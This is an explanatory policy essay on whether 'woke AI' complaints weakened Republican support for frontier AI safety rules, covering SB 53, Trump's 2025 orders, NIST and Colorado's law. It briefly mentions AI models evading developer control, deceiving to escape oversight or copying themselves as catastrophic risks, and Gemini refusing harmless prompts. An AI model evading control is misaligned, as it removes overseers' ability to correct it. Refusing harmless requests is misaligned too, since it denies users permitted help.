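# Whether complaints about "woke AI" weakened Republican support for frontier AI safety rules

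## The claim and how it could be tested

American conservatives use the label "woke AI" for artificial intelligence systems that they think favour left-wing positions on race, gender, climate or party politics. The complaint began with chatbots around the start of 2023. Some conservatives and technology investors then widened it into the censorship frame, the argument that work on AI safety, alignment or bias is a way of suppressing conservative speech.

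In the same years, state legislatures and Congress took up a different kind of rule, for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These rules are meant to prevent mass casualties or very large damage by having developers write safety plans, run tests and report incidents. Many Republicans, including President Trump, have resisted them. Complaints about "woke AI" may have caused this resistance, or the two may have developed separately over the same period.

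### From social media to chatbots

Before ChatGPT was released, Republicans had spent most of a decade accusing Facebook, Twitter and YouTube of silencing right-wing users. Roose's July 2025 New York Times article, *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, describes the fight over AI as a repeat of that dispute, with the same legal threats, hostile hearings and hand-picked examples. The social media dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Republicans challenged the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts about coronavirus vaccines and election fraud. In 2024 the Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure had been lawful.

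OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and conservative writers soon began testing it. A National Review writer asked for a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden and got a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited", according to Fox News. ChatGPT wrote Tim Meads of the Daily Wire an elaborate story about Biden winning a debate, but refused when he swapped the names. Much of this was play, but in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, which USA Today published in February 2023, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked what would happen if people looked things up with a chatbot instead of Google and Wikipedia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "shortcomings around bias".

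The critics' complaints about ChatGPT's answers had some basis. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes an April 2023 test that asked ChatGPT to answer only "Support" or "Not support" to pairs of opposite statements. ChatGPT consistently supported abortion rights, single-payer healthcare, a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes. It contradicted itself on other pairs, rejecting both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) cites 15 political tests, 14 of which placed ChatGPT on the progressive side, but cautions that many such studies ran each test only once, although the answers vary from run to run.

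*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) surveys research that found most frontier models still show a mild to strong left-leaning bias on highly polarised topics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which ordinary users also noticed a leftward slant.

It is less clear why the models lean left. Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, an essay in a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, attributed the lean largely to a side effect of safety training. A model freshly trained on much of the internet may produce racial abuse or recommend bleach for a stomach ache. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Levin guessed that slurs cluster on forums that also praise Trump,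 so training a model to avoid slurs also moves it away from mainstream conservative views, even though OpenAI had told its raters to avoid partisan judgments. Brookings suspected the raters' own opinions. On either account, conservatives saw political bias in the same training that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

The standard example came in February 2024, when Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for pictures of America's founding fathers got Black, Asian and Native American men in eighteenth-century dress. Elon Musk and other critics called the company "woke", as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024). About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes.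 Engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than they intended and refused harmless prompts.

The episode remained a political issue long afterward. A year later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Google had tried "to tell us that George Washington was Black", and The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* calls the outrage a rallying cry for the right. By the summer of 2025 House Republicans had subpoenaed AI companies over censorship, and Trump had signed an order against "woke AI". Yet Google's account of the failure describes a mistake about demographic variety in pictures, and nothing in it has to do with catastrophe.

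### How "safety" came to cover both

The claim links complaints about "woke AI" to frontier safety rules through the term "AI safety," which came to cover several different concerns. Axios' *AI safety's partisan battlefield* (2024) traces how this happened. The term came into use about a decade earlier among researchers who feared that an advanced system might develop aims hostile to humanity. As companies and police forces adopted AI, ethicists and social scientists warned of race and sex bias in lending, hiring and law enforcement, and this concern also became known as AI safety. After ChatGPT, companies added "guardrails" against lies, hate speech and bias, which became the part of AI safety that the public encountered every day. Someone whose only contact with AI safety was a chatbot declining to write a poem about Trump could reasonably conclude that the term referred to such refusals.

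Some of the blurring came from inside the field. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a post by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, researchers worried about human extinction adopted the broad term "safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. For a time they used "alignment", the work of making a system pursue the goals people intend, as a narrower word for the extinction problem, but its meaning blurred too.

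In a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that the people who had policed "hate speech" and "misinformation" on social media were bringing the same programme to AI under the name of alignment. He expected AI to become the control layer for everything, so he thought the fight over what AI is allowed to output would matter far more than the fight over social media posts. Fortune (2023) observed that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

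Andreessen dealt with killer AI separately from his argument about censorship, and on other grounds. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, complained that its believers offered no testable hypothesis, compared them to an apocalypse cult, and warned that incumbent companies would use their fears to form a protected cartel. A reader could therefore have come to oppose frontier safety rules without the speech argument.

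The separation did not last. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his October 2023 manifesto, which puts "existential risk" and "trust and safety" in a single list of enemies. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, a conservative commentary, merges the two completely, treating the runaway-machine scenario as largely a distraction and "safety" as a cover for political censorship. But it also gives reasons other than censorship, objecting that a halt to research would only hurt American technological progress and that big AI companies lobby in Washington for rules that shut out competitors.

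### Three things a law can regulate

Behind the shared vocabulary are three targets of regulation, and a legislator can favour rules on one while opposing rules on another.

Content policy concerns what an AI system may say, or what people may publish with it. California's AB 2839 let people sue those who spread "materially deceptive" AI-made audio or video about elections, and allowed satire only with a label. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and others challenged the law and won in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The judge found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). The charge of censorship applies directly to this type of law.

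Algorithmic discrimination law concerns unfair treatment of protected groups when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, included a duty to prevent such discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the state dropped this duty in a replacement law in May 2026.

Catastrophic risk is the business of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines the risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve a model that does one of three things:

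- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

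None of these duties concerns political opinion, misinformation or offensive language. They do affect speech in one way, because developers will probably train their models to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. SB 53 doesn't cover information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A determined critic could still call the refusal censorship, though it would be an odd example of it.

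Few AI bills resemble SB 53. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the states in 2025. About 320 dealt with deepfakes, 33 were broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's, and a dozen were AI safety bills. A politician who attacks "AI regulation" in general may therefore be thinking little, or not at all, about frontier safety rules.

### The strong version and the weak version

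The causal claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the censorship argument turned Republicans against safety rules of every kind, including frontier safety rules that have no provisions about content. If this is right, noticeably more Republicans would have backed those rules had nobody made the censorship argument and everything else stayed the same.

In the weak version, complaints about "woke AI" had less effect on people's views of catastrophic risk, but made rules harder to pass by discrediting the vocabulary, especially "safety" and "alignment", and the institutions that used it. The former research director at Britain's institute holds a similar view, writing that the Trump administration and technology interests exploited the confusion of safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely shared fears. The former director is unsure how well this worked ("I'm not sure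 how successful it's been") and names only one result, some rebranding of the work as "AI security".

The two versions predict different things.

| Evidence | If the strong version is right | If the weak version is right |
|---|---|---|
| What officials say | They cite censorship when they oppose frontier safety rules, as well as when they complain about chatbots | They avoid or attack the word "safety" and rename the bodies that use it, while some of the work carries on |
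| How Republicans vote | They vote against bills that contain no content provisions | They divide, and bills stall or pass only after a change of wording |
| What Republican voters think | Their support for frontier safety rules falls after the frame spread, and by more than Democrats' support | Their support for the rules holds, but the "AI safety" label costs a proposal some of it |

The strong version is easier to refute because it rules out more outcomes. A run of Republican votes for bills like SB 53, or steady support among Republican voters through 2024 and 2025, would be strong evidence against it. The weak version is consistent with almost any outcome except enthusiastic Republican support. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a pollster describes the same rule to two random groups of Republicans, as "AI safety" to one and as "security testing" to the other, and compares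 their answers.

Timing is a problem for both. The frame spread in steps, through the ChatGPT complaints of early 2023, Andreessen's essay, Gemini, and then the presidential order of July 2025. Frontier safety bills are about as recent. SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, dates from 2024, when the frame was already in circulation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. For votes, at least, there is almost no earlier record to compare with the later one.

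### Rival explanations

Five other explanations would produce Republican opposition to frontier safety rules. A party that dislikes regulation in general would dislike these rules too. Republicans who see AI as a race with China may fear that any duty on American developers helps China. Industry lobbying may have moved votes, and MultiState recalls that SB 1047 drew a massive amount of it. Loyalty to Trump may keep Republicans from voting for rules they would otherwise accept. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). The fifth explanation is federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, which can overlap with all the others. A Republican may object to a state rule because a state made it, or to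 a federal rule because it overrides the states.

Several of these motives can affect votes on a single bill. A bill introduced in June 2026 would require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A legislator could vote against it because they oppose the audits or because they want states to keep regulating AI development.

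For this reason, a gap between the parties does not by itself show what caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans favour mandatory testing. Either the censorship frame or a dislike of regulation could explain the 15-point gap. The gap might also be older than ChatGPT. Or it might have opened because Democratic support rose while Republican support stayed the same, in which case the frame did not reduce Republican support. A small gap among voters also would not show whether the frame weakened support among Republican politicians. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) describes a poll in which both parties' voters favoured such rules at a time when the president did not.

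Politicians' stated reasons are useful but limited evidence of their motives. A politician may talk about censorship because audiences like it while acting for a donor or out of worry about China. Another may be persuaded by the censorship charge but never mention it in a debate on incident reports. Cases where the competing explanations would lead to different behavior are more informative. A Republican who attacks woke chatbots and still votes for a frontier safety bill counts against the strong version of the claim. It would be good evidence for that version if a Republican who supported such rules came to see them as censorship and changed sides while the bill, the lobbying and the president's position stayed the same.

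## What official texts using the censorship argument object to

From late 2024 onward, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration used the censorship argument in official documents. The wording of these documents shows whether officials objected to content policy, to algorithmic discrimination law, or to safety work as a whole, including work on catastrophic risk. It is poor evidence of their private motives.

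### Congress looks for censorship

The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, treated AI as the next stage of the dispute over social media. In December 2024 the committee published a staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about "content moderation and suppression", according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He wanted to know whether officials had coerced the companies or colluded with them.

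Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls these demands subpoenas, which would have legally bound the companies, but the Benton Institute describes letters. Engadget adds that the demands covered January 2020 to January 2025 and asked about efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". These questions concern content policy and discrimination. Neither account mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

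Jordan's choice of companies is more ambiguous. The same 16 had signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024, in which they promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks and to study harmful bias. Because one pledge included both subjects, Jordan's search for censorship also covered the companies that had promised safety tests.

The Senate Commerce Committee took the argument further in a document about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American computer networks and infrastructure. The committee warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were moving on from social media to AI. It advised members of Congress who were considering new AI rules and "AI-focused government agencies" to remember what had happened to CISA. Congress had created the agency with broad bipartisan support to protect national security,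 but the committee believed it had become "an unaccountable censorship agency" under Biden.

This argument can apply even to a frontier safety bill with no content provisions. If officials will sooner or later turn security powers against speech, a bill that mentions only nerve agents and cyberattacks offers little reassurance. A senator who believed this could vote against a federal testing body while agreeing that the risks are real. The strong version of the causal claim needs a link of this kind between woke chatbots and catastrophic risk, and the CISA document provides one. But the committee proposed a milder remedy than its warning might suggest. It recommended legislation to make agencies' communications with private companies more transparent, which would be compatible with a testing body.

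### The word "safety" in Paris and at NIST

Vice President Vance made separate arguments against AI safety and ideological bias in his speech to the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology.

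The second of the four points he then listed was that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The third was that AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". As an example of censorship, he cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which he complained required American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He did accept one kind of safety rule, saying that stopping a predator from reaching a child online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion.

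Vance's line that drew attention was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) also quotes his next sentence, in which he said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. This is the argument of accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it. A politician who accepted it would resist frontier safety rules even if no chatbot had ever refused to praise Trump.

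Some of Vance's admirers did treat limits on speech and precautions against disaster as parts of a single European approach. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation built on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it.

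A few weeks later, an official document combined the two complaints. In early March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, sent a revised research agreement to the consortium of about 200 outside partners that worked with its US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had created the institute to test advanced models. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told partner scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The new phrase resembled one in an executive order that Trump had signed in January. Biometric Update goes further, reporting that NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives.

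On either account, NIST removed terms used by people who study catastrophe and by people who study discrimination in the same edit, and replaced them with a complaint about political bias. No other administration document comes as close to treating all safety work as ideological. But the edit only changed the wording of an agreement, and a scientist could still test whether a model helps with a cyberattack without calling the work "AI safety".

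NIST later took "safety" out of the consortium's name as well. It said the change was "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). NIST also said it needed the change to carry out Trump's AI plan. The renamed consortium has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, so the technical work continues under another name, which fits the weak version of the claim. But a government that only wanted companies to adopt AI faster would probably have dropped "safety" too, and NIST did not mention bias or censorship in the statements The National quotes.

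### The "woke AI" order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" and released a broad AI Action Plan. He told an audience in Washington that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

The White House's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is much narrower than the speech. It applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. It targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump defined as including distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in images, and building in ideas such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. He gave three examples without naming the models. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers, which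 matches the complaints about Gemini. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even if that was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

That hypothetical apocalypse is the only catastrophe in the order. Trump called DEI an "existential threat" to "reliable AI", though safety researchers normally use that phrase for threats of human extinction.

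The order works through contracts. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

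Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. After that, agencies were to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. A company that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and must then pay for removing its model. A company can meet the neutrality principle by being open about its choices, for instance by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

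Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. A developer could therefore sell a left-leaning chatbot to the public without breaking the order. It could also comply with both the order and California's SB 53. Even a refusal to explain how to make a pathogen would not obviously break the order, because the truth-seeking principle governs how a model answers and doesn't require it to answer everything.

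The order is therefore a content policy for government purchases. It shows that the administration could act on its complaint about woke AI without changing safety testing. But this is only weak evidence against the strong version of the claim, because the order's wording would have been the same even if its drafters had strongly opposed safety testing.

### What the AI Action Plan cut and what it kept

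The AI Action Plan is a better test because the same officials dealt with content and catastrophic risk in one document. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the plan was written by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They could have cut both subjects if they had regarded safety as a cover for censorship.

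Official texts that use the censorship argument cut language about content. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also directs agencies to buy frontier models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The officials were probably relying on a general idea of what "AI risk" documents contain rather than on the framework itself.

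They kept the work on frontier risks and proposed more of it. The Plan puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with the developers. The risks it names are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. SB 53 also covers all of these except explosives. The Plan's reason for the evaluations is that foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with the risks now found in American ones.

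Other passages in America's AI Action Plan come close to the concerns of researchers who fear loss of control. The plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It proposes a programme, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control systems and resistance to attack. It also calls for government and industry to prepare for AI failures that affect critical services, and for CISA to amend its response manuals accordingly. The Senate Commerce Committee had cited CISA as a warning against new AI bodies, but the administration was evidently still willing to give the agency AI security work.

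The Plan's vocabulary changed more than its substance. "AI safety" does not appear in its recommendations, which use the terms security, robustness, control and national security risk. The Plan applies "alignment" to models once, in a proposal to check Chinese systems for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The researchers' term therefore refers to political slant in the Plan.

This is strong evidence that the complaint about woke AI was aimed at content, because officials who made the complaint in one chapter treated weapons risks as real in another. It is weaker evidence about frontier safety rules, because the Plan doesn't require developers to test, publish or report anything. CAISI is to evaluate models "in partnership with" the companies that make them. The only firm requirement of this type applies to institutions with federal research money, which would have to order synthetic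 DNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. The Plan calls for enforcing that requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

When the Plan objects to regulation of AI developers, it makes the ordinary case against regulation, in a chapter that does not mention censorship. It says Biden's revoked executive order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy". It recommends limiting federal AI funds for states whose rules might make the money less effective, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws".

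### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump joined the two arguments more closely on December 11, 2025. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), seeks preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. He gave three reasons for acting against state AI laws:

1. Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
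2. State laws are "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models".
3. Some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

Only the second reason came with an example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Trump objected that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

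The argument depends on the word "impact". Suppose a bank uses software that accurately predicts who will repay a loan, and the software approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another. A developer who must avoid unequal impact might adjust the scores until the approval rates are closer. The adjusted scores would predict repayment less accurately, and in the order's terms the law would have forced the model to give false results. The argument is weaker if the original scores were wrong, for example because the software learned from records of past discrimination. Correcting them could then make the predictions more accurate as well as more equal.

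Trump had good reason to write "may", because Colorado had postponed the act and he could not point to a false result caused by a law not yet in force. The act was still a natural example for presenting state regulation as woke, because it included a duty about protected groups. SB 53 would not have served that purpose. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, welcomed the order as a blow against "woke, anti-free-speech state efforts".

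The order does not mention frontier safety laws or catastrophic risk by name, so readers have to examine its instructions to see whether it threatens those laws.

The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A law doesn't have to be biased to fall under these provisions, so a frontier safety law could fall under them just for being burdensome.

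The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, received the instruction that depends most on the bias argument. It was to explain within 90 days, by March 2026, when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Under this theory, a state that makes a company alter a true output is ordering it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids, so federal law prevails. Whatever the theory's merits against Colorado's law, it does not fit SB 53, because SB 53 does not make developers change true answers.

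Two provisions on disclosure fit SB 53 much better, because its main duties are to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

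The objection to compelled disclosure is a free speech argument about the government making a company speak, while the censorship argument is about silencing people. It protects the developer, who may have left-wing political opinions or none. It is also in some tension with the July order, which let companies prove their neutrality by disclosing system prompts and evaluations. A defender could answer that a seller accepts a contract's terms freely, whereas a state law binds everyone.

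The order also directs White House advisers to draft a federal law, which must not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, states' own use and purchase of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". The list does not mention catastrophic risk, though the last item leaves room to add it. Trump was willing to protect child safety laws from preemption but did not extend that protection to frontier safety laws.

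### What happened to Colorado's law

Federal officials acted on the bias argument in Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026 to stop the state's AI act. According to LexBlog, xAI claimed that the state was compelling developers to build its preferred viewpoints into their products. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, the department argued that the act's disclosure requirements were compelled speech, that its discrimination provisions made companies take account of race and sex, and that its compliance rules were too burdensome.

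Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general, because legislators were already rewriting the act. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement. It omits the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The new law mostly requires transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes documentation and disclosure duties, and consumer rights, that apply when software materially influences an important decision about a consumer. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, though xAI's suit could delay it.

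The federal campaign was at most one of several causes of the repeal of Colorado's act. According to LexBlog, Polis had invited changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. Technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates had criticised it for reasons that had little to do with woke AI. The lawsuits probably hastened the repeal and may have influenced which provisions legislators dropped. Colorado's act was an algorithmic discrimination law, so its repeal removed no rule about catastrophic risk.

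### Was the complaint a pretext?

Critics of the administration suspect that it used "ideological bias" as an excuse to remove safeguards it disliked for other reasons. Smith's title makes part of this case, that bias in AI is a matter for science and not ideology. The former research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute goes further, charging that the administration exploited the confusion over "safety". Conservatives reply that the complaint is sincere. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, wants a federal framework to separate protections "such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

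The table compares both readings with the documents.

| Document | Where it alleges censorship or bias | Other objections | Frontier safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary letters, March 2025 | Content moderation; efforts against "harmful bias" and discrimination | Government pressure on companies | Not raised |
| Senate Commerce document on CISA | Federal agencies that police speech | Unaccountable officials | Warning covers new AI agencies of any kind |
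| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | European misinformation rules; biased AI | Overregulation; help for incumbents | Dismissed as hand-wringing |
| NIST research agreement, March 2025 | "Ideological bias" in AI | Economic competitiveness | Loses the term "AI safety" |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | DEI in models that agencies buy | None | Not raised |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Misinformation, DEI and climate language; biased models | Bureaucracy | Testing and research kept; no duties on developers |
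| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Colorado's discrimination law; changes to "truthful outputs" | Patchwork of rules; interstate commerce | Not named, but within reach of the disclosure provisions |

The critics have three good pieces of evidence. NIST removed "AI safety" from an agreement, citing concern about ideological bias, although testing whether a model can help with weapons is not obviously ideological. The Action Plan ordered the deletion of a reference that the framework did not contain, which suggests that the order was meant more as a gesture than as a change to the text. And in December Trump used a discrimination law to illustrate his case, but gave officials powers that could reach any state AI law he considered a burden.

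But the bias argument was not a pretext, because the administration gave its other reasons openly. Vance complained about overregulation before he came to bias. The Plan criticizes bureaucracy in its first chapter and turns to free speech in its second. In December Trump put the patchwork of state rules first. If the bias argument were removed from each document, nothing would be left of the July order. The December order would lose its Colorado example, its instruction to the FTC and part of the Commerce Department's task, but the other reasons could still support the lawsuits, the threat to broadband money and the disclosure standard. Vance's case against safety talk would be unaffected.

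This result weakens the critics' claim that the bias argument was a cover for something officials were unwilling to defend openly. It also weakens the strong version of the causal claim, because if the objections to frontier safety rules stand without the censorship argument, the documents give little reason to think that argument produced them. The argument may still have helped win support for the objections, since a campaign against woke laws is easier to explain to Republican voters than one against 50 sets of compliance rules.

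The conservative reading fits the July documents well but the December order less well. Someone who applied the America First Policy Institute's distinction consistently would leave SB 53 alone, because it is a transparency law with no ideological mandate. But Trump's order treats state disclosure rules as candidates for preemption, and the Justice Department later attacked Colorado's disclosure requirements alongside its discrimination provisions. The administration thus claimed more power over state transparency rules, which are most of what frontier safety laws require, than the complaint about woke AI could justify.

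## What drove White House decisions on testing frontier models

President Trump's orders on woke AI and state laws left open whether the federal government should test frontier models. He faced that decision three times. In January 2025 he repealed President Biden's AI order, which had required developers to report their safety tests. On May 21, 2026 he called off the signing of an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of new models, and on June 2 he signed much the same order with a shorter review period. Free speech and left-wing ideology were part of the case for the repeal, but officials and reporters did not cite them as reasons for either decision in 2026.

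### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text published in the Federal Register, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

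Developers had to report on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make reporting mandatory. The reporting duty covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

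The same order committed the government to "advancing equity and civil rights" in AI policy. It mostly dealt with equity and model testing in separate sections, but its definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers look for. Developers would have to report red-team results under guidance that NIST had not yet written, so a suspicious reader could imagine the government collecting reports on what chatbots said about race. Until that guidance was written, the tests that developers had to report concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself, but not political opinion.

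At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump said he would cancel it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He also accused Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, of using AI to censor political speech. Trump was objecting to officials using AI for censorship rather than to left-leaning chatbots, and the safety tests had no bearing on either.

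In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Republican Party, 2024). The party wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence passage, in a chapter on the economy, does not identify the left-wing ideas or mention safety tests. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, saw the promise instead as a backlash against Biden for trying to make AI law "by executive decree".

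Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's actions in a single list, with the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's introduction complained about DEI, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. To carry out the revocations, he told agencies to stop implementing "radical DEI ideology". Although this instruction, taken literally, made DEI the reason for ending the safety reports, it is poor evidence of why the AI order was on the list, because it also applied to orders on ethics pledges and Arctic drilling.

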